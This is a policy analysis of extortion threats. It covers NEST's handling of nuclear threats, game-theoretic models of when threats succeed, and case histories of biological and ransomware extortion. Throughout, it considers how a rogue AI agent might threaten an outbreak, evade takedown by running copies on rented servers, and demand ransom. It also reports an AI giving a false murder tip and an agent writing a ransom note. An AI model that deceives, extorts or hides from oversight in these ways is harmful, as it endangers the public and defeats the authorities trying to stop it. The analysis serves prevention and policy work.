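The drawbacks are better documented. In 1977 the government acknowledged NEST's existence because the team could not deal with local police and politicians while officially not existing, but the habit of leaving local officials out lasted much longer. The Mirage Gold exercise involved more than 800 people from federal agencies, while state and local police took little or no part. A review of the exercise objected that local authorities had their own duties to the public and needed to know what was going on. Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the Energy Department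 official responsible for NEST, wrote that the organisers had "stacked the deck" by placing equipment in advance and leaking the location of the fake bomb. Rigging an exercise does a lot of damage to a secretive organisation that hardly ever meets a real case, because it has to learn from exercises.

Secrecy also depends on the sender, who can make a threat public. The Wilmington thief threatened to send samples of uranium to newspapers and anti-nuclear groups if he was not paid, which would have exposed the case even if the FBI wanted to keep it secret. By 1991 the Department of Energy had accepted that a crisis might become public. Under its rules, a joint information centre was "essential", the department's statements at the site had to be factual, and the FBI had to be consulted before their release.

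False alarms could take up a lot of time. The New York search ran round the clock at first. Some staff used the internet to choose places to search by intuition, favouring storage units, warehouses and shipping companies, and started again when they reached the end of the list. In late 2005 a container set off a radiation alarm at a port in Sri Lanka and left before anybody could check it. It could have been on any of up to six ships. The White House set up a task force, satellites tracked the ships, and NEST teams boarded one before it reached Hamburg and two others off the American east coast, but they did not find the source. It was a discarded industrial instrument source of a kind used for mapping boreholes, and it was in Mumbai, in a container of scrap metal that Indian inspectors had already declared clean.

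These two alarms show how much a government will do once it decides it cannot rule out a bomb, although neither began with an extortion letter.

### Why the threshold was hard to set

Officials deciding whether to search face a problem that a simple formula makes clearer. Let q be the chance that the threat is real once the experts have assessed it, r the chance that a search would find and disable the bomb in time, L the loss if the bomb went off, and C the cost of searching. A search is worth making if

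q × r × L > C.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one letter in a thousand is real and that a bomb would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that the assessors would recommend a search for 95% of real bombs. NEST deployed for about a dozen of the first 100 or so threats, so take 12% as the share of hoaxes that get through. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a threat is real once the assessors have recommended a search is

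q = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.999) ≈ 0.8%.

After the assessment, the estimated probability of a real bomb is about eight times higher than before, but in more than 99 cases out of 100 the searchers will still find nothing. If a search had an even chance of success when there was a real bomb, it would save about 390 lives on average, which easily justifies sending 45 people to Los Angeles.

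On the same assumptions, about one in 17,600 of the letters that the assessors dismiss is real, and a search after a dismissed letter would save nearly three lives on average. A government might well pay for that search too. When the possible loss is this large, almost no letter seems safe to ignore, so the formula gives officials little help in deciding when to search.

Two considerations weigh against searching. First, r may be far below a half, particularly when a letter names only "New York" rather than one company's offices, because searchers have little idea where to look. Second, NEST has a limited number of specialists, and those looking for an imaginary bomb in one city are unavailable for a real one in another. Both depend on the particular letter, so a fixed rule would not work well.

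The 95% in this example is invented, and nobody could replace it with a measured figure, because measuring how often assessors miss real bombs would require cases involving real bombs. The record shows that the American system was good at not chasing hoaxes, but its ability to recognise a real threat has been only partly tested, in cases such as Wilmington, where the thief supplied a sample.

### NEST today

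NEST changed the "Search" in its name to "Support" in 2002 and now does much more than look for bombs. A NEST brochure lists at least 19 teams and programmes, including ones for responding to weapon accidents, forecasting how a radioactive cloud would spread, and tracing the origin of nuclear material. Most of its members are still laboratory staff who volunteer for periods on call. In 2023 its annual budget was $260 million, and it was sending searchers to about a dozen large public events a year, such as the Super Bowl.

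The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), which the department approved on August 5. NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. A single NEST director now approves each alert and deployment. When lives or vital national interests require an immediate decision, the director may depart from standing rules but must explain why in writing within 24 hours. Since 2018, NEST has also trained and equipped FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to disable a nuclear device with remote advice from the laboratories, so the response depends less on how fast specialists can fly in.

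The 2026 order does not cover how officials should judge a written threat. The 1991 order at least named the programme that judged such threats. Procedures may exist in classified documents, several of which the 2026 order lists as references.

### If an AI wrote the message

Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how this system would handle machine-written text. Claude's false murder tip ended up in a police spam folder. In the ransomware attack that became public in July, an agent wrote the ransom note, so a profile based on the note's style might not have described any real person. Neither incident tested a trained examiner, so the rest of the argument must depend on how the method works.

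Technical detail is worth less when everybody can produce it. A convincing drawing raises the odds that a threat is real by the ratio

P(drawing | real) / P(drawing | hoax).

If nine in ten real bomb-makers but only one in ten hoaxers could send a good drawing of a bomb, receiving one would multiply the odds that the threat was real by nine. If a language model let nine in ten hoaxers send one too, the drawing would not change the odds at all. In practice, drawings may keep some value as evidence, because AI companies train their models to refuse such requests and weapons scientists may spot a design that looks right but would not work. Still, the 1975 New York letter alarmed investigators because its author seemed to know some physics, which is much less remarkable in a letter today.

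Wording would probably lose more of its value as evidence. A language model can imitate a physicist or an angry person who spells badly. If the Wilmington thief had used one, Miron might have had no grounds for saying that the thief lacked technical training. Comparing the message with known writings might show which model produced it, but many people and agents may use the same model. A company that runs the model on its own servers could perhaps search its records for the text, but it would have no such records if a rogue agent were running its own copy on rented machines. Investigators would then have to look for clues to the sender in hosting accounts and payments, much as the FBI once got clues from the person who collected the money.

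Receiving and sorting messages would also become harder. The American counts up to the mid-1990s average four or five nuclear threats a year, few enough for specialists to study each one. An agent could send thousands overnight, each in a different voice. It could also publish them, and a quiet investigation does little to prevent panic once the public has read the threat. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (National Academies, 2024) warns that AI could make false information about such threats more damaging.

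The division of labour between police and scientists would still apply to threats from AI agents, as would the practice of weighing a small chance of disaster against the drawbacks of responding. NEST's detectors would help only with radioactive material, so other threats would need their own specialists and search methods. The most useful practice to keep is checking claims against physical evidence, such as whether a container is missing from an inventory, because the result doesn't depend on who made the threat.

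The Orlando police were right to ask the writer to show that he had a bomb, but they should not have accepted a drawing. Officials facing an AI agent could make the same request, and they would need to insist on evidence they could test, like the vial of uranium at Wilmington.

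## When does an extortion threat succeed, in theory?

Suppose the ministry in the invented case has tested the agent's evidence and still cannot rule out an outbreak. The ministry must choose between paying and refusing, and the agent then chooses between causing the outbreak and dropping the matter. This two-step game is enough to work out when paying makes sense, and why the ministry might doubt the threat even if the agent could carry it out. Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways a threatener might overcome that doubt, but most of them are poorly suited to a disaster that can happen only once.

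### When is it worth paying?

Let L be the loss from an outbreak, p the chance of an outbreak if the ministry refuses, and q the chance if it pays. Let D now stand for the sum demanded, rather than for the default outcome. Refusing costs the ministry pL on average, and paying costs it D + qL, so the ministry gains by paying only if

D < (p − q) × L.

If an outbreak would cause a $10 billion loss, and paying would cut its probability from 0.1% if the ministry refuses to 0.05%, the right-hand side is 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million. The ministry should refuse any larger demand.

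The gap between p and q reflects assurance, and it is zero if the agent will attack whatever the ministry does. If the agent is likely to make further demands, D must also include everything it will collect later.

Any payment below the limit leaves both the ministry and the agent better off than an outbreak would. The online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that, by this comparison, the payoffs have the same structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade.

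The condition can also be written as p − q > D/L, which gives the smallest reduction in risk that is worth buying. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a similar threshold for a nuclear war. He asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before the Soviet Union preferred to strike first, and called the answer the critical risk:

critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first).

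Each term is the value the Soviets put on that outcome. If they valued no war at 100, striking first at 80 and being struck first at 0, they would attack once they thought an American attack more than 20% likely. Ellsberg worried that if the critical risk was low, even a highly ambiguous warning could make an attack look rational. Extortion has the same weakness when the demand is small compared with the loss. If an agent demands $1 million and threatens a $10 billion loss, paying makes sense if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, and no official could measure a difference that small.

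Suppose news of the payment draws 20 imitators, and the ministry pays each of them $5 million too. It has now spent $105 million but avoided only $5 million of expected harm, because the imitators would not have threatened anybody if it had refused the first demand.

| What happens | Payments | Expected harm remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry refuses | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
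| It pays, and nobody imitates the agent | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| It pays, and 20 bluffers imitate the agent | $105 million | $5 million | $110 million |
| It pays, and the 20 imitators are as dangerous as the first agent | $105 million | $105 million | $210 million |

If the first payment draws n imitators, the condition for paying becomes (1 + n)D < (p − q)L, even if all the imitators are bluffing. With 20 imitators, the most the ministry should pay per demand falls from $5 million to about $238,000.

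If the ministry paid the first agent, it would probably pay the second too, even if it had planned to refuse everybody else, because the figures that persuaded its officials the first time would be the same in the second letter. This is the basic argument for a no-concessions policy. The figure of 20 is invented, and the real number would depend on how many others could make a believable threat and how many learned of the payment. A secret payment would attract fewer imitators, though other copies of the same agent might well know about it.

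### When is it worth leaving the agent alone?

The agent also offered to drop its demand for money if the police left its accounts alone. Let T be the harm the agent does if the state tolerates it, such as the money it steals. Let s be the amount by which a takedown would raise the chance of an outbreak. The state should tolerate the agent only if

T < s × L.

If a takedown would raise the chance of a $10 billion outbreak by 0.05 percentage points, it would add $5 million in expected harm. An agent that stole $500,000 a month would do that much harm in ten months.

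This comparison overstates the case for toleration because it assumes that the state must act now or never, when usually it can also act next month. Waiting a month costs the state $500,000 in stolen money and leaves it with the same decision. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from a takedown by more than 0.005 percentage points, for example because the police use the time to find more of the agent's servers. If the agent uses the month to become more dangerous, the state loses the money and also faces a greater threat.

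The risk also depends on how thorough the takedown is. Stopping every copy at once may leave nothing to carry out the threat, unless the agent has already set the harm in motion. Closing three accounts out of four may provoke the agent and leave it able to respond. A state that has found only three accounts could therefore have good reason to wait until it finds the fourth, and then to act immediately.

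### Why the threat may be empty

Both conditions treat the chance of an outbreak as fixed, but that chance depends partly on what the agent would do after a refusal. Suppose causing the outbreak would leave the agent worse off by the equivalent of $20 million, mostly because governments would then hunt it much harder. An agent that cares only about its own gains would not carry out the threat after a refusal.

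The ministry can predict that the agent won't attack after a refusal, so it refuses. The agent can predict the refusal, so it has no reason to send the letter. Reasoning like this, from the last move to the first, is called backward induction. It exposes the *commitment problem*, which is that the threat would work if the agent could bind itself to attack after a refusal, but it can't. Threatening a bigger disaster doesn't help, because the argument holds for any size of L. It may even leave the agent worse off, because a bigger disaster would provoke a bigger hunt for it.

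In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) described threats as having a "built-in implausibility" for this reason. He listed four ways a threatener might overcome it. The threatener could bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational (or, as with Hitler, actually be irrational).

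*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, gives an example of a forfeit. A seller would part with a car for 6,000, and a buyer would pay up to 10,000. The seller signs a contract to pay a third party 5,000 if he sells for less than 10,000. A sale at 9,000 would now leave him with only 4,000, less than the car is worth to him, so the buyer can believe him when he refuses that price. The buyer has to learn of the contract in time. If he has meanwhile publicly bound himself to pay no more than 6,000, they cannot make a deal.

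A contract like this probably wouldn't work for an outbreak. The forfeit would have to be worth more than the $20 million that the attack costs the agent, and no court would enforce the contract. An agent might try to bind itself in software instead, but the ministry would need a way to check that it had.

Even a perfect commitment to attack after a refusal would raise only p. To lower q, the agent would need a separate commitment not to attack once paid. An agent that loses by attacking may not need this second commitment, because it has no more reason to attack after payment than after a refusal. It could still demand more after the ministry pays.

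### Threats that pay to carry out

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener that cannot bind itself to do the harm after a refusal, or to refrain after a payment. The paper also assumes that the threatener can carry out the threat only once, which fits a threat to start an outbreak. Under these assumptions, the threatener cannot extract any money if carrying out the threat would leave it even slightly worse off.

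The situation is different if the threatener would gain by doing the harm, for example because someone else has offered to pay for it. (Strictly, such a threatener isn't an extortionist, since it already has a reason to do the harm.) The Helsinki slides work through a game of this kind. In each period the victim decides how much to pay, and the threatener then either waits or carries out the threat, which ends the game. Suppose that carrying out the threat gains the threatener b and loses the victim a larger amount, L.

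If everybody knows which period is the last, the threatener will attack in that period whatever the victim pays, because attacking gains it b and it has nothing left to wait for. The victim therefore pays nothing in the last period. In the period before, the threatener knows that waiting will bring it no money, so it attacks. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the victim never pays and the threatener attacks at once.

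If the game has no last period, the threatener may have something to wait for. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar received next period. A payment of m every period is worth m/(1 − δ) in total. The threatener prefers waiting to attacking if that total is at least b, and the victim prefers paying to suffering the loss if the total is at most L. Regular payments can therefore keep the threat from being carried out if

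(1 − δ)b ≤ m ≤ (1 − δ)L.

Suppose the threatener would gain $1 million by an attack that costs the victim $10 billion, and a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today. Both sides would prefer an arrangement with ongoing payments of anywhere between $10,000 and $100 million a month to an attack. The model doesn't determine which amount they would agree on. It also allows an outcome in which neither side expects the arrangement to last, so the victim pays nothing and the threatener attacks immediately.

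A single payment would not work here. An agent that already has $5 million can still gain another $1 million by attacking, so the payment leaves q as high as p. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, make this argument about countries. A lump sum leaves the stronger country free to attack the next day, whereas regular tribute gives it something to lose. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual payments, and the Mongols collected modest but regular tribute across a huge empire with fairly small forces. Schwarz and Sonin mention a possible exception, the legend that the Romans gave Attila the Hun all their gold, leaving him with much less reason to conquer the city.

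Regular payments can also make the recipient stronger. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, war would be worth 1 a year to an aggressor that had received no tribute, and 1 + c/(1 + c) to one that was receiving c a year. Each payment makes war more attractive, so the tribute needed to prevent it rises towards about 1.62 a year. If both countries are risk-averse, so that large losses hurt them more than proportionately, there may be no stream of payments that keeps the peace. The weaker country may then do better to fight early. The same problem could arise for a ministry whose monthly payments bought an AI agent more servers.

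The assumption of an endless future fits a rogue agent poorly, because the police are trying to shut it down. If both sides knew the date on which the agent would be gone, the arrangement would unravel. An uncertain date makes the agent less patient. If it had a 10% chance of being shut down each month, the smallest payment that would keep it waiting would rise from $10,000 to about $109,000 a month.

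### A reputation for punishing

An extortionist who expects to meet more victims has a reason to punish one who refuses, because the others may hear about it. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models an extortionist who meets a fixed number of victims one after another. A "tough" extortionist always punishes a refusal. A "weak" one loses by punishing, so it does so only for the sake of later income. The victims don't know which kind they face, so a weak extortionist can profit by behaving like a tough one.

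Let c be what it costs the extorter to punish, r what the punishment costs the victim, and n the number of victims left, including the present one. In the simplest version, where all the victims are willing to pay if the price is right, a weak extorter is certain to punish a refusal if the victims' estimate of the chance that it is tough is at least

c / [r × (1 + r/c)ⁿ⁻²], for n of 2 or more.

In an example from Dal Bó and colleagues, an extorter faces ten victims, and a victim who is punished loses 1.3 times as much as the extorter loses by punishing. With two victims left, they would need to think it 77% likely that the extorter was tough for the threat to work. With five left, about 6% would be enough, and with all ten left, about 0.1%. So when many victims remain, even a slight suspicion can support the threat. In earlier models of reputation without payments, building a reputation was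 worthwhile only if the series of victims was long enough. Dal Bó and colleagues find that an extorter who can take money can profit with as few as two victims.

A weak extorter never punishes the last victim, because there is no later victim to influence. That victim will pay no more than r times the chance that the extorter is tough, which is the payment condition with q equal to zero. If an agent can cause only one outbreak, the first victim is also the last, so a weak agent has no reputation to gain by attacking. The ministry then has to guess whether the agent would attack even at a loss.

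Dal Bó and colleagues apply their model to corrupt judges. American lawyers disagreed about whether a judge who took bribes would also have given unfairly heavy sentences to defendants who didn't pay. In the model, the judge has a reason to punish them harshly, because it persuades later defendants to pay. One judge found to have been extorting defendants had sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County, Illinois. But a judge can keep passing sentences, whereas an agent that caused an outbreak would have used up its threat, and the governments it hoped to influence might well decide to destroy it rather than pay.

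An agent could build a reputation by carrying out smaller threats. That would be some evidence that it keeps its word, but weak evidence that it would cause an epidemic, which would have far worse consequences for the agent. A reputation also attracts impostors. Dal Bó and colleagues mention a model by Smith and Varese in which people with no connection to the mafia pose as mafiosi to collect protection money. Somebody might similarly claim to be an agent that had already carried out an attack.

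Having many victims can also make a threat credible by covering the expense of preparing to carry it out. In a model that Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas published in 1997, the extorter pays for the means of punishment in advance. A gang that already employs enforcers saves little by not using them, so its threats are easier to believe. But it has to recover the expense from many victims, and if there are only a few, extortion does not get started. This makes extortion less promising for an agent with only one threat to make, unless a single government can pay as much as many shopkeepers would. In *Extortion*, a later study of gangs and shops, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) found that gangs may destroy property even when everybody acts rationally, and that they may become more active when police protection increases. A government therefore cannot assume that greater efforts against extortionists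 will reduce the number of threats.

### Leaving the outcome to chance

During the Cold War, the United States wanted to deter the Soviet Union from taking West Berlin, which NATO's forces could not defend. A threat of nuclear attack was hard to believe, because carrying it out would have meant national suicide. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an essay by a former student of Schelling's, this was the problem behind his idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance". Fighting over Berlin might get out of hand and lead to nuclear war whatever either government wanted, so the Americans did not have to convince anyone that they would choose one. In Schelling's version, the threatener says that it may or may not carry out the threat, and "even I can't be altogether sure".

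Schwarz and Sonin put this idea into their model. Instead of choosing only between peace and war, the aggressor can take a visible action that leads to war with a small probability, ε. It can repeat the action if the victim still refuses. Running the risk is worthwhile for the aggressor if

(1 − ε) × (value of the payments) > ε × (cost of the war to the aggressor).

Suppose the agent hopes for payments worth $1 million and would lose $20 million if the outbreak happened. It would accept a risk of an outbreak of up to 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A 1% risk would cost the agent $200,000 on average and the ministry $100 million. In the model, a blackmailer that could collect nothing by threatening certain disaster may be able to extract almost everything the victim stands to lose if it threatens a risk of disaster instead.

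Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the French diplomat d'Eon, who had copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence about invading England. He threatened to reveal it unless the king gave him money and let him stay in London. Publication would have made him a despised traitor in both countries, so the French did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments of the letters and vague hints about the rest. Each hint harmed the king slightly and increased the chance that the English would look for the whole collection. The king gave him an allowance and let him stay.

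D'Eon could reveal his secrets a sentence at a time, but a nuclear bomb is what Schwarz and Sonin call an indivisible threat. They argue that it gives a country much less bargaining power than a large conventional arsenal. They also find that a victim will pay nothing if the blackmailer can impose harm only a limited number of times and cannot impose just a small risk of harm. An epidemic seems closer to the bomb than to d'Eon's secrets. Power cuts come in many sizes, so a threat to infrastructure better fits the theory's conditions for success.

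Threatening a small risk of an epidemic does not completely solve the problem, because the victim has to be able to see the risk. The Soviet government could see American troops in Berlin and judge for itself how a clash might develop, but a ministry cannot see a 1% chance of an outbreak at a site it has not found. If the agent only reports that it is running such a risk, the ministry has another unsupported claim to assess.

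The risk also has to stop when the victim gives in. Suppose the agent has created a 1% chance of an outbreak and can only reduce it to 0.6% after payment. Paying is then worth at most $40 million to the ministry, rather than $100 million. Delay increases the risk. A 1% risk each week adds up to about 9.6% over ten weeks, so the outbreak could happen before the ministry gets the payment approved.

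### Choosing how much to demand

The agent in the invented case also has to choose a sum without knowing how much the ministry would pay. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* examines this problem for countries that threaten war. If the coercer knew how much the target would give up to avoid a war, it would demand that amount and always get it. Sechser then supposes that the target may be "tough" or "weak", and the coercer knows only the odds of each. It can make a small demand that both kinds would accept, or gamble on a large one that only a weak target would accept.

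In terms of ransom, suppose a weak government would pay up to $5 million and a tough one only $1 million, and that attacking after a refusal costs the agent $20 million. If τ is the chance that the government is tough, the agent does better to ask for $5 million when

(1 − τ) × $5 million − τ × $20 million > $1 million,

which means when τ is below 16%. At higher values of τ it should ask for $1 million. It can therefore choose sensibly and still meet a refusal, if it demands $5 million and the government turns out to be tough.

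Sechser concludes that, contrary to common sense, threats by powerful countries may fail more often because their power encourages them to ask for more, and threats against targets that seem determined may succeed more often because coercers ask them for less. His example of a coercer asking too much is Stalin, who demanded territory from Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators tried to find out what the Finns would accept by pointing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns refused the main demands, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland eventually lost more territory than Stalin had asked for.

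A weak government also has a reason to refuse if it expects another demand. Paying $5 million now would show that it is weak, and the agent would ask for $5 million again. If the government refuses, the agent might conclude that it is tough and ask for only $1 million next time. If the later demand counts for half as much as the present one, because it may never come, the most a weak government should pay the first time falls from $5 million to $3 million.

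Sechser's model has the opposite gap from Shavell and Spier's, because it assumes that a refusal always leads to war. It can help predict how much an agent would demand if governments believed its threats, but it cannot explain why they should believe them. The certainty of war also makes refusing very harmful. By contrast, at the ministry's 0.1% chance of an outbreak, a refusal costs $10 million on average, and a rich government could accept that loss solely to discourage later demands. Refusing would be much harder to justify if officials thought an outbreak likely.

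### Threats in the laboratory

These models assume that people do whatever gets them the most, but participants in experiments often don't. *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011) had pairs of people play a 15-round game. In each round, one player demanded money from the other, who either paid or refused. The first player could then punish a refusal. If both cared only about money, the extorter would never punish, and the victim would refuse every demand.

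Most victims paid. The extorters punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, although on purely financial grounds they should have learned to stop. Bolle and colleagues found this behaviour consistent with spite, meaning that a player gets some satisfaction from the other's losses. Very few victims refused every demand, but punishment did not make the rest more obedient. They either ignored it or reacted against it. They would pay tribute but resisted losing their money bit by bit, which casts doubt on the idea that an extortionist does best by taking a little at a time.

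Anger may also make threats credible. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested this with 294 people. In one version of their game, the first player could share, leaving her with $7 and the second player with $13, or grab, leaving her with $17 and him with $3. If she grabbed, he could accept the $3 or punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero. In half of the sessions, he could send her a message beforehand.

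Their theory is that people become frustrated when they get less than they expected. A second player who makes a threat and believes it will work expects to get $13. If the first player grabs anyway, the second player can get at most $3, and he is angry enough to give that up to hurt her. If he had expected her to grab, he would not have been frustrated and would have taken the $3. Making the threat can therefore create the motive for carrying it out.

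The results broadly fit the theory. First players who received a threat shared 66% of the time, compared with 46% of those who received some other message. When a first player grabbed, 43% of the second players who had made threats punished her, compared with 18% of those who had sent some other message. Some of that difference may arise because people already inclined to punish chose to make threats. The overall rate of punishment was about 30% whether or not second players could send messages. But the link between threats and punishment remained when Dufwenberg and colleagues compared each person's choices across rounds.

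Both experiments are a reason to be careful with the claim that a threat is always empty if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. A ministry that refused because of backward induction alone would be assuming that the agent is more consistently self-interested than these participants were. The experiments are a poor guide to catastrophic threats, though, because punishing was cheap and the punisher survived it. Even at this scale, people punished less when it cost more. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' sessions without messages, 65% of second players punished when it cost them $1, but only 8% when it cost $5.

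## Have biological and infrastructure threats extracted money?

Threats to spread poison or disease have rarely made money, and police caught several of the people who tried to collect. Ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can sell the key, has made far more. Most of the gangs that use it now also steal data and charge for keeping it secret. Victims paid them about $820 million in 2025. The gangs have targeted hospitals and fuel suppliers, among others, and people do sometimes pay when an essential service is at stake.

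### Cyanide in Japanese sweets

On March 18, 1984, masked men kidnapped Katsuhisa Ezaki, the president of the Japanese confectionery company Ezaki Glico. They demanded ¥1 billion and 100 kilograms of gold, but he escaped after three days. In May a group calling itself the Monster with 21 Faces wrote that it had put cyanide in Glico's sweets. The company withdrew its products from shops, lost more than $21 million and laid off 450 part-time workers.

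The group then moved on to other food companies, including Morinaga, and offered better proof. That autumn more than a dozen packets of Morinaga sweets containing cyanide turned up in shops, with labels warning that they were poisonous, and nobody died. The police supervised at least two ransom deliveries, but nobody collected the money. A police chief whose force had let a suspect's car get away killed himself, and the group then announced in August 1985 that it would stop. The police never identified any of its members, and the time limit for the last charges ran out in 2000.

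No payment is publicly known. In June 1984 the group announced that it forgave Glico, which is consistent with either a secret payment or a loss of interest. The group had shown that it could poison food, and it frightened the whole country. But Glico's losses came from withdrawing its sweets and from customers' fear, and a ransom could not have undone either once the threat was public.

### Demands for a change of policy

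In January 1984 the premier of Queensland, Joh Bjelke-Petersen, received an anonymous letter threatening to spread foot-and-mouth disease unless the state reformed its prisons within twelve weeks. An outbreak of the livestock disease could have ruined Australia's meat trade. The state offered a reward of A$45,000, later raised to A$75,000, for catching the writer, and a cattlemen's union offered A$450,000, as Carus recounts in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998).

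*Victoria clue in Aust. blackmail* (The Press, 1984) reports that detectives at first believed the writer came from Victoria, because a man who seemed to know him well had telephoned a clergyman in Melbourne. The writer, who had demanded prison reform, turned out to be Peter Vivian Wardrop, a 37-year-old murderer serving a life sentence in a Townsville jail. None of the accounts mentions proof that he could obtain the virus. A news bulletin by NQTV (1984) shows that a man was on trial for the threat by June. In December the premier said he had received a similar letter, this time with a three-month deadline.

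Jeremy Kerr, a New Zealand businessman, had much better proof. In November 2014 he wrote anonymously to the dairy company Fonterra and to Federated Farmers, a farmers' association. He threatened that infant formula containing 1080, a pest-control poison, would reach shops in China and one other country unless New Zealand stopped using the poison by late March 2015. He enclosed samples of contaminated formula, which together held enough 1080 to kill between 13 and 33 infants, according to the judge in *R v Kerr* (Venning, 2016).

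Kerr didn't ask for money, but he earned royalties from a rival pest poison and stood to gain perhaps NZ$10,000 to NZ$30,000 if the government banned 1080. Fonterra put its losses at more than NZ$20 million, and all the affected parties claimed a total of more than NZ$32 million, over a thousand times the upper estimate of Kerr's gain. The police spent over NZ$4 million on a ten-month investigation in which they assessed about 2,600 people. Otago Daily Times' *Jail for 1080 blackmailer* gives the cost to the country as more than NZ$37 million, which is roughly the claimed losses and the police costs combined.

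An official at the Ministry for Primary Industries told the court that the threat could have cut New Zealand's GDP by NZ$7.5 billion, or 3%, if importers had suspended trade, according to the NZ Herald. He called the threat credible. New Zealand still kept using 1080, and the deadline passed without any poisoning. Venning found no evidence that Kerr had ever intended to poison anything.

A detective visited Kerr in June 2015 because he was among those who had had access to 1080. Kerr then posted an anonymous letter withdrawing the threat, and DNA from its envelope helped convict him. He was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. Anonymous extortionists have difficulty offering assurance because every reassuring message gives the police more potential evidence.

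The case also shows why a government might refuse even when the proof is good. Nobody could have checked whether Kerr had more contaminated formula, so the dairy industry would have needed much the same precautions even if the government had given in.

### Sixteen cases of biological extortion

Carus confirmed 180 cases in which a criminal, a terrorist or someone he could not classify used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. Of these, 137 were only threats or hoaxes. Extortion was a motive in 16 of the 180 cases (about 9%), and the usual target was a food or grocery company. No known terrorist group was responsible for any of the 16. Carus knew of only one extortionist who was capable of carrying out the threat.

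These are some of the better-documented examples. The size of the Tesco demand and the reduction of the sentence in that case come from court rulings that Venning reviewed.

| Case | Demand | Money handed over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Tucson, April 1978 | $750,000 | Police left a smaller sum, which nobody collected | Apparently never identified |
| Five companies in Britain, 1989 | More than £600,000 | None reported | Police traced a call; five years in prison |
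| Three British supermarket chains, 1994 | £12 million | £475,000, as part of a police operation | Two arrests; five and eight years |
| Tesco, 1995 | £250,000 | About £7,000 | Eight years, cut to six on appeal |
| Sainsbury's, 1995 | £100,000 | None reported | Four years |
| Five British dairies, 1995–96 | £250,000 | An unstated sum, paid into an Austrian bank account | Arrest at withdrawal; three years |
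| Seven-Eleven Japan, 1996 | ¥120 million | None reported | Arrest while trying to collect |

Michael Just, who threatened the dairies, was probably the only capable extortionist. He had a degree in microbiology and sent the companies test tubes of live bacteria. The man who threatened Sainsbury's claimed to have HIV-infected blood, but his samples were pig's blood. Both men went to prison. Just's bacteria samples may have persuaded the dairies to pay, but he didn't get to keep the money.

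The Tesco blackmailer, Frank Riolfo, came closest to making a profit. He persuaded the company to issue him a bank card and withdrew about 3% of what he had demanded before the police caught him. The police usually had their best chance of making an arrest when the extortionist came for the money or telephoned, as at Union Oil.

The Seven-Eleven extortionist signed a note as the "new fox-eyed man". The original fox-eyed man was a suspect whom detectives had seen during the Glico-Morinaga case twelve years earlier. So a famous extortion attempt can attract an imitator even if it collected no money, and publicity may matter as much as payment.

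Like the nuclear record, the list would miss companies that paid quietly. It also ends before criminals could demand cryptocurrency.

### Three attacks on essential services

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, discovered that a gang called DarkSide had locked some of its business computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and soon paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The key DarkSide supplied worked so slowly that Colonial relied largely on its own backups. The pipeline restarted on May 12. In June the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million.

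A week after the Colonial attack, a gang called Conti locked the computers of Ireland's public health service, the HSE. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper records. The gang reportedly demanded about $20 million, and the government refused. On May 20 Conti handed over the decryption key for free, but still threatened to sell or publish patients' data unless the HSE negotiated. Ireland still did not pay. Even with the key, the HSE took until September to unlock all its servers, and the attack cost it roughly €100 million.

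Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth, processes payments and insurance claims for much of the US health system. In February 2024 an attacker working with the BlackCat gang brought it to a halt, and many pharmacies and hospitals could not get paid. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million. BlackCat's leaders apparently kept all of it and disappeared, cheating the partner who had carried out the attack. In April another gang, RansomHub, said it had the stolen data and made a second demand. Nobody has publicly confirmed a second payment. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024.

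The ransom was about 0.7% of the company's loss. The company suffered most of that loss despite paying, and criminals still had the data, so the low percentage doesn't mean the ransom was good value.

### How many victims pay

Ransomware attacks are still increasing. Three counts put the number of victims in the third quarter of 2026 between 2,627 and 2,830, and each was reported as a record. The lowest comes from *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) and the highest from *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

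Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely, because each draws on a different group:

- Sophos (2026), a security company, reported on victims whose data the attackers had managed to encrypt.
- Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) covers clients of Coveware, its incident-response business.
- Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports on 29 negotiations handled by the security firm GuidePoint.
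- Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.
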